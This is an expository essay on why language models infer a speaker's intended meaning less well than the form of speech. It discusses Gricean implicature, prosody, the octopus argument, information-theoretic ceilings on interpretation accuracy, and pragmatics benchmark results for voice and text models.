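# Why language models find the meaning of speech harder than its form

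## What is said, how it is said and what is meant

Language models are programs that learn to predict what comes next in a text or, more recently, in a stream of encoded speech. Companies now build voice assistants on them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, in conversation or by dictation. They leave things unsaid, as people do in ordinary talk. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that covers how listeners work out what was left unsaid. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the study of how context influences meaning. Language models handle the words of speech better than what the speaker intends by them. A hesitant answer is a demanding test because the speaker's intention can change while the words stay the same.

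In a test scenario from *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a cheap flight and the assistant offers one that leaves at night. After a second of silence, the user answers haltingly, "That could work...", with the voice trailing off. The user would rather travel by day but has not mentioned it. A human travel agent who heard this answer would ask what was wrong. If the user had said the same words at once and sounded bright, the assistant could go ahead and book.

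The words here are the three that a transcript would show. The delivery is everything about how the user says them, including the silence beforehand. Words and delivery together make up the form of the utterance. The communicative intent is what the user wants the assistant to recognise from that form. The intent is acceptance in the bright version and perhaps reluctance in the halting one. The listener observes only the form and has to infer the intent from it.

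### From what is said to what is implicated

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of this inference in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He used "what is said" for something close to the conventional meaning of the sentence, and introduced the verb "implicate" for what a speaker conveys beyond that. An implied meaning, or implicature, usually rests on the expectation that people in a conversation cooperate, each contributing what its purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

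Grice illustrates the maxim of relevance with a motorist beside a stalled car who tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." Literally, the reply states only where a garage is. But the motorist has no reason to think the passer-by is uncooperative, and the reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was, or might be, open with petrol to sell. The passer-by knows that the motorist can work this out and does nothing to prevent it. The passer-by therefore implicates that the motorist can probably get petrol there. Few people go through these steps consciously, and Grice required only that an argument like this could replace the listener's intuition.

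The passer-by could cancel the implicature by adding "but it may be shut", without self-contradiction. Other theorists dispute much of this theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes relevance theory, which replaces the maxims with a principle of communicative efficiency, and another approach that relies on convention and on the general explanation of intentional action. On any of these views, the listener still has to infer the speaker's intention from evidence.

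In the flight example, the words provide some evidence of what the user means. "That could work" is weaker than "that works", and by the maxim of Quantity a fully satisfied user might have chosen the stronger sentence. But plenty of people say "that could work" when they are pleased, so the listener has to judge from the delivery. Grice's scheme barely covers delivery. The maxims of Manner concern how a speaker says something, but his examples are about word choice, as when a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" instead of saying that she sang. He mentions tone of voice only in passing. Pauses fit better with his remark that, in cooperation outside conversation, we expect a partner in a shared task to act with "reasonable dispatch". Someone who takes a long time to answer an easy question violates that expectation, so the listener looks for a reason.

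Most implicatures survive rewording. If the passer-by had mentioned a filling station just past the corner, the motorist would have drawn the same conclusion, because the conclusion depends on the content. Grice made an exception for cases where the manner of expression enters into the reasoning. By extension, an implicature that rests on delivery does not survive transcription, which keeps the content and drops most of the manner. Such an implicature may also be vague. Where several suppositions would each explain the speaker's behaviour, Grice took the implied meaning to be an open-ended "either this or that or that". In the user's case, the trouble might be the hour, the price or the airline. The halting voice gives a perfect listener a reason to ask, but not enough information to infer that the user prefers to travel in the daytime.

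### Prosody, paralinguistic cues and disfluency

Prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech, can change what a sentence means. Hirschberg gives examples in *Pragmatics and Prosody*. In "Anna frightened the woman with the gun", a short break after "woman" means that Anna has the gun, while a break just after "frightened" means that the woman has it. "John only introduced MARY to Sue", with the stress on Mary, means that John introduced nobody else to Sue. If the stress is on Sue instead, the sentence means that he introduced Mary to nobody else.

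Prosody can also convey an attitude. Someone asked "Did you feed the animals?" may reply "I fed the GOLDFISH" with a scooped, fall-rise melody, which conveys doubt about whether the goldfish were the animals in question. The same melody on "EIGHT in the MORNING", in reply to a boss who wants an early start, conveys disbelief, so the melody has no fixed meaning that a dictionary could list. Hirschberg reports that most empirical studies conclude that one contour can carry different meanings in different contexts.

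A paralinguistic cue is anything in the voice, other than the words, that informs a listener. For example, "fine" said with a sigh conveys something different from "fine" said through clenched teeth. Barr, in *Trouble in Mind*, locates such information in the "acoustic packaging" of an utterance, outside its propositional text. Paralinguistic cues overlap with prosody. A slow tempo is part of prosody, and it is also a paralinguistic cue if it signals that the speaker is unsure.

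Disfluency is any break in the flow of speech, and it is common in ordinary talk. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) quotes a British academic's answer to a question about a colleague's prospects. A tidy version would be "Mallet said he felt it would be a good thing if Oscar went." The actual answer included "Mallet said Mallet was uh said something about uh" and ended "if u:h . if Oscar went", where the colon marks a drawn-out sound and the full stop a short silence. It contains a self-correction ("said" to "was" and back), a repetition ("if... if") and several filled pauses, which are sounds such as "uh" and "um" that speakers make during a delay.

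Hesitation is disfluency that delays speech, heard as silence, a filled pause, a stretched sound or a restart. Kirjavainen and colleagues (2021) cite rates of roughly two to six disfluencies per 100 words of spontaneous speech, so a listener who took every one as a sign of reluctance would hear reluctance in almost any conversation.

### Signal and symptom

Whether the halting user means the assistant to notice depends on what "mean" requires, and Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of the word. Spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor is mistaken about that, and somebody rings the bell to get this across. Roughly, to mean something in this second, fuller sense, a speaker must intend to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, and must intend the audience's recognition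 of that intention to help produce it. Communicative intent is an intention of this kind.

A frown can be a symptom or a signal. A spontaneous frown is natural evidence of displeasure, as spots are of measles. Someone may also frown deliberately to convey displeasure, and an onlooker who recognises that intention can conclude from it that the person is displeased. A speaker produces a signal in order to be understood, whereas a symptom informs without any such intention. Grice's later discussion of people who protest too much contains the same contrast. When a speaker unintentionally gives too many assurances, the listener may begin to doubt the speaker's certainty, but if the listener takes the excess as intended, it indirectly conveys that the matter is controversial.

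Researchers disagree about how to classify filled pauses. On one view they are involuntary by-products of trouble in speaking. Clark and Fox Tree argue that they are English words, with "uh" announcing a minor delay and "um" a major one, so they avoid the term "filled pause". On this account, other meanings would arise by implicature. If Ann says "good-bye" to Ben as he walks towards her, she conveys "go away", though the word itself only expresses farewell. Similarly, a speaker who announces a delay can convey that they are searching for a word or want to keep their turn. Barr thinks it unlikely that speakers intend filled pauses as messages about content, but holds that listeners use them anyway.

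A two-way division may be too coarse for prosody as a whole. Wilson and Wharton, in *Relevance and prosody*, maintain that prosody contributes to open communication and also to covert or accidental information transfer. Billy Clark (2007) summarises their scheme in *'Blazing a trail'*. It places natural signals, such as a smile or an affectionate tone, between mere signs, such as a drunken slur, and properly linguistic signals. A smile has a communicative function even when it is unplanned.

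The assistant booking a flight often has equally good reason to ask about a user's reluctance whether the user showed it deliberately or let it slip. The distinction matters more when the assistant might see a message where there is none. If a user pauses to look at a calendar and the assistant answers "you sound unhappy with this", it has attributed an intention the user never had.

### String prediction

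Language models learn from strings of text. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. If "That could" is followed by "work", the penalty is 2 bits if the model gave "work" a probability of one in four, and 1 bit if it gave one in two. Training minimises the sum of these penalties, −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. No term in that sum represents what the speaker intended, so intention affects training only through the traces it leaves in the string, for example when "that could work" comes just before "is there anything earlier?"

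Speech can go through the same procedure. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common method, in which an encoder converts the sound wave into a sequence of whole numbers and the model predicts these as it would text. In another design, the model receives the sound as continuous vectors. Either way, developers usually start with a model trained to predict strings, then train it further on examples of good answers.

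### Three ways to build a voice system

A cascaded system chains models together. One transcribes the speech, a language model answers the transcript, and a third reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this, and OpenAI acknowledges that information could get lost between the models. With an ordinary transcript, the language model receives the same three words whether the answer sounded bright or halting. According to Lu and colleagues, the older cascades also treated about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of the user's turn.

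A turn-based audio-language model takes in encoded sound and produces sound within a single model, so the hesitation may reach the part that composes the answer. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was of this type, but it still waited for the user to stop speaking. It detected the end of a turn by silence, so a brief pause could trigger a reply too early. Researchers also call models that listen and speak in turns half-duplex, as *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) does.

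A full-duplex model listens while it speaks. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, chooses many times per second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. It can also produce backchannels, short responses such as "mhmm" that do not claim the turn. It delegates harder questions to a separate model, so here too a cue in the user's voice may have to be passed from one model to another. Lu and colleagues count more than a dozen recent systems that claim to be full-duplex, but their designs differ. In some, a separate controller merely stops the speech when the user interrupts, while in others the model itself processes both voices in parallel.

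### What "harder" means

Models can find intended meaning harder than form without failing at meaning altogether. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She doesn't state a refusal, but it can be inferred from the question, the answer and ordinary knowledge about parties, all of which are available in text. In another example from the same entry, Carla, a dispatcher in sunny Denver, asks a truck driver named Don about the weather on the road. Don is in a blizzard and answers, "The weather's lovely." Carla cannot see the snow. Speakers often mark irony by intonation, and if Carla misses it, she may expect the truck on time.

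"Harder" means that models perform worse on cases like Don's than on cases like Barb's. In Don's case, the words and their context are no longer enough to convey the intended meaning, and the listener has to get the rest from the delivery. The cleanest comparison keeps the user's need the same but removes it from the words. For example, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day" becomes "That could work...", said haltingly.

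Such a fall can have different causes. A model that received only the transcript never had the evidence, and a person reading the same transcript would do no better. A model that received the sound may have lost the hesitation in the encoding, or may have detected it but still booked the night flight. These failures need different fixes, and the size of the fall alone is not enough to tell them apart.

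## What the words alone can reveal about a speaker's intention

A model that receives only the transcript of "That could work..." misses the silence before the answer and the trailing voice. How much of the user's intention it can still recover depends partly on what it learned about intentions from its training text and partly on how much evidence those three words contain. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known argument about what models can learn from text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved a theorem about how much evidence the words contain. The argument and the theorem are easy to confuse because both conclude that words are not enough.

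### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller claim that a program trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between written or spoken forms and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, which lie outside language. They write it as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, in which each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to an intent i that it can evoke. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. A listener first reconstructs the sentence's conventional meaning, which is the same in every context, and then deduces the intent from that meaning, the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

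Training text contains many expressions but none of the intents behind them, so a learner that has seen only expressions has nothing to match them with. On this view, more text does not help because it only adds more expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, since the messages only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that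 in answer to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to explain how to make a weapon from them. To help, the octopus would have to connect the words with actual bears and sticks, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail. When they gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

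The catapult reply matters more for voice assistants than the bear example. A accepts the reply because people who write English sentences normally intend something by them, so A looks for an intention and finds one. Anyone who judges an assistant by how sensible its answers sound may also be reading an intention into them.

Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems that learn only from strings. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from dialogues marked for success, or from exercises that label how two sentences relate. Today's assistants fall partly outside the argument because, as Cheng and Cotterell point out, developers now routinely adjust models to people's judgements of which answers are better, and those judgements carry information about successful communication that raw text lacks. Training on sound does not put a model outside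 the argument, because sound is also form. A model that learns to predict encoded speech gets a fuller record of what speakers did, but that record still doesn't include their intentions.

### Traces of intention in text

A speaker's intentions affect the form of what they say. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) that every intention a listener can recover must have some correlate in the signal, since communication would otherwise be impossible. People who want different things tend to say different things, and a program that observes enough of what they say can learn the effects of their intentions without observing an intention directly.

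They also suppose that the octopus had tapped the transatlantic internet line and read the world's web traffic for 20 years. It still would not recognise a bear, but it would have read a lot about bears, sticks and animal attacks. If someone asked how to fend off a bear with sticks, it might well have something useful to suggest. Current language models are roughly in this octopus's position, and they handle such questions easily. Bender and Koller had anticipated the argument that more text would help. They answered that people keep forming new intentions, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that the octopus learns by memorising, when the dispute is about whether a learner can generalise from text to situations it has not read about.

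*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the numerical representations of words in language models onto those of images in vision models, accurately enough to retrieve the visual concept from the text alone. Text therefore preserves a good deal of structure about the kinds of things that words refer to. But such a map does not show what a particular speaker wants from a listener.

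Sahlgren and Carlsson think their opponents treat understanding as a single thing, which is the fallacy named in their paper's title. Their example is a person who approaches a door with a heavy load, looks at you and calls out "door!" Someone who answers "yes, it is" understands the word but not the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson later describe a robot doorman that understands the request because it can see, through a camera, the stack of boxes in the caller's arms. The word "door!" would not be enough without the boxes. So their argument works against the claim that intentions are unlearnable in principle, but it does not show that the evidence for a given intention will be in the words.

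Intentions are hard to put into a formula. It is unclear whether an intention belongs to a word, a sentence or a whole turn, and speakers are not always the best judges of their own ("I did not mean it like that"). A listener can also misread a request and still meet the need behind it, for example by taking the boxes from someone who wanted the door opened. Any measurement of how well models recover intentions has to settle these questions, usually by giving the model a short list of possible intentions to choose from.

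### Predicting text by modelling its author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains how string prediction could lead a model to represent intentions. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate, and produce an utterance. Only the utterance reaches the training data. But whoever wrote the first half of a document usually wrote the second half too, so information about the author helps predict the rest. If a text begins by arguing that root vegetables are sentient, a good guess at the next sentence depends on what else such an author would believe. In the same way, a model can predict "is there anything earlier?" after "that could work" only if it allows that the speaker may be reluctant.

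Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write. A toy experiment shows both effects. In an imaginary encyclopedia, some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

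Something similar happens with real text. In an experiment that Andreas reviews, Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to predict whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value changed the attitude of the reviews the network generated. Andreas calls such findings narrow slices of intention, useful for specific tasks. They also come from documents in which the author gives many clues, such as reviews, whereas a user who says "okay" may leave none in the text.

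More recently, in *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The sentence before the ending expresses pride in one version, so the sender wants recognition, and asks for blunt criticism in the other. Kwon then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states, on the state just before the model would reply. The probe distinguished the two intentions without error in all six models tested, even for phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

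Two of Kwon's variations bear on the dispute with Bender and Koller. The probe did almost as well (99%) on two models that had been trained to predict strings but not to follow instructions, so the feature does not depend on human feedback. It also reached 87 to 95% when the message only hinted at the intention, for example by mentioning that the birdhouse was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. Word counts alone reached 65% on these messages, so vocabulary may explain part of the result. However, representing the intention does not guarantee a suitable reply. One small model offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition, and stopped almost entirely when Kwon strengthened a related pattern in its internal state.

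None of this requires a model to have intentions of its own. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, distinguish three criticisms that are often confused: that models cannot learn meaning from form, that their words have no connection to the things they refer to, and that they have no communicative intentions. They doubt that models have such intentions, since models do not keep stable goals from one session to the next. A booking assistant could lack them and still be good at working out what the user intends.

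### What a perfect learner could work out

So far the two sides have argued from thought experiments and examples. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) looked for a proof, starting from another of Bender and Koller's cases. In this case, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, has to run a program without ever having seen a program's output. Critics objected that code contains indirect evidence of its meaning, because programmers write tests into it. A line such as "assert x == 3" indicates what x should equal at that point, and most such lines are true.

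Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that could check, without limit, whether any two expressions had the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if every expression keeps its value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" always equals 8. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the first string that equals it, so expressions with the same value get the same label.

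If values vary with context, the learner can fail. The proof uses a family of tiny programming languages that differ only in one hidden number. Each program contains a number n and checks whether n is below the hidden number. Suppose the hidden number is infinite and the learner tests some programs, the largest with n = 1,000. Every check comes out true, as it would if the hidden number were 1,001. The learner therefore represents both languages the same way, although they give different answers from n = 1,001 onwards. The same problem arises with any finite set of tests.

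According to Merrill and colleagues, their result would hold even if an all-knowing oracle answered questions about speakers' intents instead of the values of expressions. They acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages. Their standard is also stricter than the one we apply to people, since the learner has to be right in every context.

Text teaches more if speakers behave predictably. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, imagine speakers who follow Grice's maxims, and so try to be informative and brief. Having said "I have two cats", such a speaker will hardly ever add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second: if it is true, the other must be true as well. The sentence "One is orange" would be a more likely continuation. From this habit they derive a test that uses only the probabilities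 of texts. Sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end),

where "end" means that the text stops. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. A model that predicted such speakers perfectly would thereby contain the facts about entailment, even though nobody had taught it any. Counting sentences in a corpus would be a hopeless way to get there. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test needs about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, to work for four-word sentences, and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones.

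*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities revealed entailment better than chance across many datasets, and better models generally gave clearer results. But on the broad datasets, entailed sentences were more likely than others, the opposite of what the test assumed. People repeat and explain themselves much more than the ideal speaker would. In books, news and reviews, at least one sentence in a thousand followed from the five before it, while the expected rate was about one in 100,000 at most.

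This supports Sahlgren and Carlsson, since the models detected a pattern produced by speakers' habits, even though the theorists had predicted the opposite pattern. But entailment is an easy case because it is part of conventional meaning and is the same for everyone who uses the sentence, whereas the reluctance behind "that could work" is specific to one speaker on one occasion.

### The uncertainty that context resolves

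Cheng and Cotterell ask how often anyone could identify the intended meaning from an utterance alone, leaving aside how a model learns. Their model of communication has three main variables. M is the meaning the speaker intends (Bender and Koller use the same letter for a relation). U is the utterance. C is the context, which is everything else, including who is speaking, where they are and what they said earlier. The context influences what the speaker wants to convey, and the speaker chooses an utterance based on the context and the intended meaning. The listener, who shares the context, uses it and the utterance to guess M.

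The amount of uncertainty about M is its entropy, H(M), which they measure in bits. Two equally likely meanings give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(M | U) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the listener knows the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when a listener knows both the utterance and the context. I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the utterance. In an example Cheng and Cotterell borrow from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" because he wants a co-worker to bring a stone slab. On the building site there is hardly any doubt about this, so H(M | U, C) is small. Somebody who finds the word on a scrap of paper could take it as a request, a warning or a label, and nearly all of that uncertainty belongs to I(M; C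 | U) because knowing the context would remove it.

The equation follows from the definition of I(M; C | U), so it is true of any language, but the sizes of its two parts have to be determined empirically. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is generally small, because people mostly understand one another.

### From uncertainty to a ceiling on accuracy

Theorem 1 in the same paper turns remaining uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Let p be the probability that a listener identifies the right meaning, and |M| the number of possible meanings. Then

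p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1).

H₂(p) stands for −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

The derivation uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose a program turns the utterance into a representation Z, such as the internal state of a language model, and then guesses the meaning from Z. How much information would someone need to correct the guess? They would first have to find out whether it is right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average. If it is right, they are done. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the true meaning is one of the |M| − 1 others, and picking it out takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. The uncertainty that remains after the program has computed Z therefore cannot exceed the sum of these costs:

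H(M | Z) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1).

The program computed Z from the utterance alone, so Z cannot contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. In symbols, H(M | Z) ≥ H(M | U). We can therefore put H(M | U) on the left of Fano's inequality, and solving for the p outside H₂ gives the theorem. Because p still appears on both sides, Cheng and Cotterell find its highest possible value numerically.

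The proof does not depend on how the program works. It holds for a perfect model with infinite training text, and even for a program trained on utterances labelled with the speakers' true intentions.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A booking assistant suggests a flight and the user's answer contains the word "okay". Let there be four possible meanings: "book it", "book it, though I'm not happy", "I heard you and I'm still thinking" and "please stop suggesting things". Before the answer arrives all four are equally likely, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. The transcript, which may contain a little more than the one word ("okay then", "okay, great"), leaves 1.5 bits on average. To find the ceiling, solve

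H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3 = 1.5,

which gives p ≈ 0.645. However good the model is, it will choose the wrong meaning in at least 35 of 100 such conversations. Now suppose that the delivery (a pause, a sigh, a bright tone) cuts the uncertainty to 0.5 bits. The ceiling rises to about 0.925.

Even the best listener may fall well short of the ceiling. If the delivery settles the meaning completely in half of all cases and leaves an even choice between two meanings in the other half, the remaining uncertainty also averages 0.5 bits, but the best listener will be right only 75% of the time. Listeners can reach the ceiling only if the most likely meaning has the same probability every time and the other meanings are equally likely.

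The printed formula works only with at least three possible meanings. With two, such as acceptance and reluctance, it divides by log₂(|M| − 1) = log₂ 1 = 0. The inequality before the rearrangement still holds and becomes H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p), so half a bit of remaining uncertainty limits accuracy to about 0.89.

### Invented languages, Mandarin pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell compared the ceilings with the performance of trained systems. They began with artificial languages of ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances each had one fixed meaning. The meaning of the other five depended on the context, so utterance 11 stood for meaning 3 in context 2 and something else in every other context. A listener could always decode these five by knowing the context, but learned nothing from them without it. By varying how often speakers used them, Cheng and Cotterell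 produced six languages that ranged from fully transparent to fully opaque. A small neural network that saw only the utterances stayed below the ceiling in every language, and did better when the utterances revealed more about the meaning.

To test a natural language, the researchers used Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun that the listener can infer. After dinner, for example, someone may ask the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" without the word for "you". The researchers collected 904,996 short utterances with one pronoun each from Chinese television subtitles. Speakers left out the pronoun in 20.3% of them. The researchers fed a sample of 50,000 utterances to three text models and three models that had also been trained on images, then trained a small network to identify the right pronoun out of twelve from the models' internal states.

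The ceiling was about 0.93. A simple baseline, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", scored 0.85, and none of the six models did much better. The pronoun was visible in almost 80% of the utterances, which inflated all the scores. The baseline guessed only about a quarter of the missing pronouns correctly. Training on images did not help, presumably because the models still had no access to the scene in which the character spoke.

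Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling of 0.93 is based on only 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. The models read the whole sentence, and the verb or the topic may also show who is meant. A ceiling that took those words into account could be higher, so the result is better evidence of how little the models gained from the rest of the sentence than of the most that anyone could gain.

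Some meanings, such as colours, can't be chosen from a fixed list. In a game designed by Monroe and colleagues, a speaker and a listener see the same three patches of colour, and the speaker describes one of them, for example as "Darkish red", so that the listener can pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell used 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly to test how closely a program could locate the colour from the description alone. A guess counted as correct if it fell within a distance of 0.2 in a colour space whose axes run from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and all six models stayed below it. A vague description can be enough for people who both see that only one patch is reddish, but a program without the patches can't use them to narrow down the colour.

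This ceiling comes from a second theorem, which replaces the continuous range of colours with a set of widely spaced reference points and applies Fano's inequality to them. The proof assumes that a guess close to the true colour always shares its nearest reference point. This holds when the true colour is itself a reference point, but it can fail when the true colour is midway between two, because even a very good guess may fall on the other side of the boundary between them. The 0.70 figure is therefore safer to treat as an estimate than as a strict limit.

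The models in both natural-language tests had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Cheng and Cotterell lacked the computing power for larger models and think it plausible that the best current ones would come closer to the ceilings. A larger model cannot raise the ceilings, which depend only on the utterances and their meanings.

### What changes when the listener has more than the words

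Despite its title, the paper proves little about learning from text. Its theorems limit how well a listener can interpret a single utterance without its context, regardless of what the listener has learned or how. A model could learn from text exactly how often users who say "okay" are reluctant and still be unable to tell which of two identical transcripts came from the reluctant user. This limit would hold even if Bender and Koller were wrong about learning.

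Most assistants do have some context. C includes the earlier conversation, so the ceiling does not apply to a model that receives the dialogue history along with the latest message. That model's ceiling depends on the uncertainty that remains given both. If the user mentioned ten minutes ago that night flights are miserable, a transcript of the whole conversation may be enough to explain a lukewarm "that could work". This helps explain why text models can often recover implied meaning even though the theorem limits what they can get from an isolated sentence.

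Delivery has no letter of its own in the model. It belongs to the utterance if U is the sound, and to what is missing if U is the transcript. The same algebra works in either case. With W for the words and D for the delivery,

H(M | W) = H(M | W, D) + I(M; D | W).

The last term is the information about the meaning that the delivery adds to the words, which researchers can estimate from recordings. Once a cascaded system has reduced the answer to a bare transcript, no later language model can recover this information from the words, although the dialogue history may supply some of it. An audio-language model that hears the answer starts with an uncertainty of H(M | W, D), which is never larger than H(M | W) and may be much smaller.

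A higher ceiling does not by itself produce a better assistant. The theorem shows neither that models given both the history and the audio must fail nor that they will succeed. A model may detect the pause and still answer from the words alone, much as Kwon's small model detected that someone wanted recognition but still offered criticism. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge this limit. They study whether a program can read a meaning from a model's internal state, which is necessary but not sufficient for the model to use that meaning.

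Some uncertainty will remain even for a listener with perfect hearing and the full history, because some users who hesitate have not yet made up their minds. The usual remedy is to ask a clarifying question, which Cheng and Cotterell's model leaves out because it covers only a single message in one direction. Asking "Would you rather fly during the day?" takes two seconds, and the answer provides new evidence. The assistant can ask this without knowing what the user meant, as long as it recognises that its best guess is unreliable, and none of these proofs rules out a model learning to recognise that.

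## How well models infer implied meaning from text

In a written test of implied meaning, a model reads a description of a scene and what the characters say, then has to work out what one character means. Because the test has no audio, a wrong answer can't result from a missed pause or tone of voice. Written tests therefore show how much difficulty would remain for a voice assistant that heard everything.

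A typical item comes from PragMega, a collection of short English stories. Nate is heading for the door. His wife draws his attention to the full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what she might be trying to convey: that he should take out the garbage, that she would like to know his plans, that he should bring his friends over, or that he should spend more time with the family. The first answer is correct, and the second is the literal reading. Test writers include literal options to see what kinds of mistakes a model makes as well as how many. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

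### Stories, sitcoms and telephone calls

Recent work builds on a 2023 study by Ruis and colleagues, which tested whether language models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no. For example, if someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the reply means no.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 943 items in English and as many in Mandarin Chinese. On the English stories from PragMega, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 97% overall, and also 97% on indirect requests and on irony. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 57% overall. Harder items came from television sitcoms, where the listener has to follow a longer conversation. On the English sitcom items, Gemini scored 95% on irony and 87% on items in which a speaker openly breaks one of Grice's maxims, while ten native speakers averaged 85% and 79%. The other models mostly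 did worse than the native speakers, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 48% on irony.

On indirect yes-or-no replies, Gemini scored 86%, but the study has no human score for these items. Gemini's training data may also have included some of the material, since PragMega is public and sitcom scripts are online. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and wrote most of the sitcom answer options themselves, which makes simple recall less likely.

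Implied meaning is harder to infer from real conversation than from invented dialogue. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 implicatures from transcripts of telephone calls. In one, a caller says "We're close to the golf course", implying that the family plays golf near home. The models had to judge whether the implied statement was true or false. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 60% of the time, while the other leading models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4, scored below chance. People scored 78%. On invented two-line exchanges, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on reached 81%, against 91% for people.

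The people read the same transcripts as the models, so hearing cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because people and models were scored differently. People rated how likely each statement was, and an implicature counted as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' own usual level. This standard was fairly easy to meet, because half the items each person saw included a later remark that withdrew the implied meaning. For a model, the statement had to be rated more likely true than false.

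A model can answer correctly without inferring the implied meaning. People usually take "some" to imply "not all". Two models got every item testing this inference right, even when the researchers removed the sentence containing "some". The models had apparently learned that "not all" statements are usually true.

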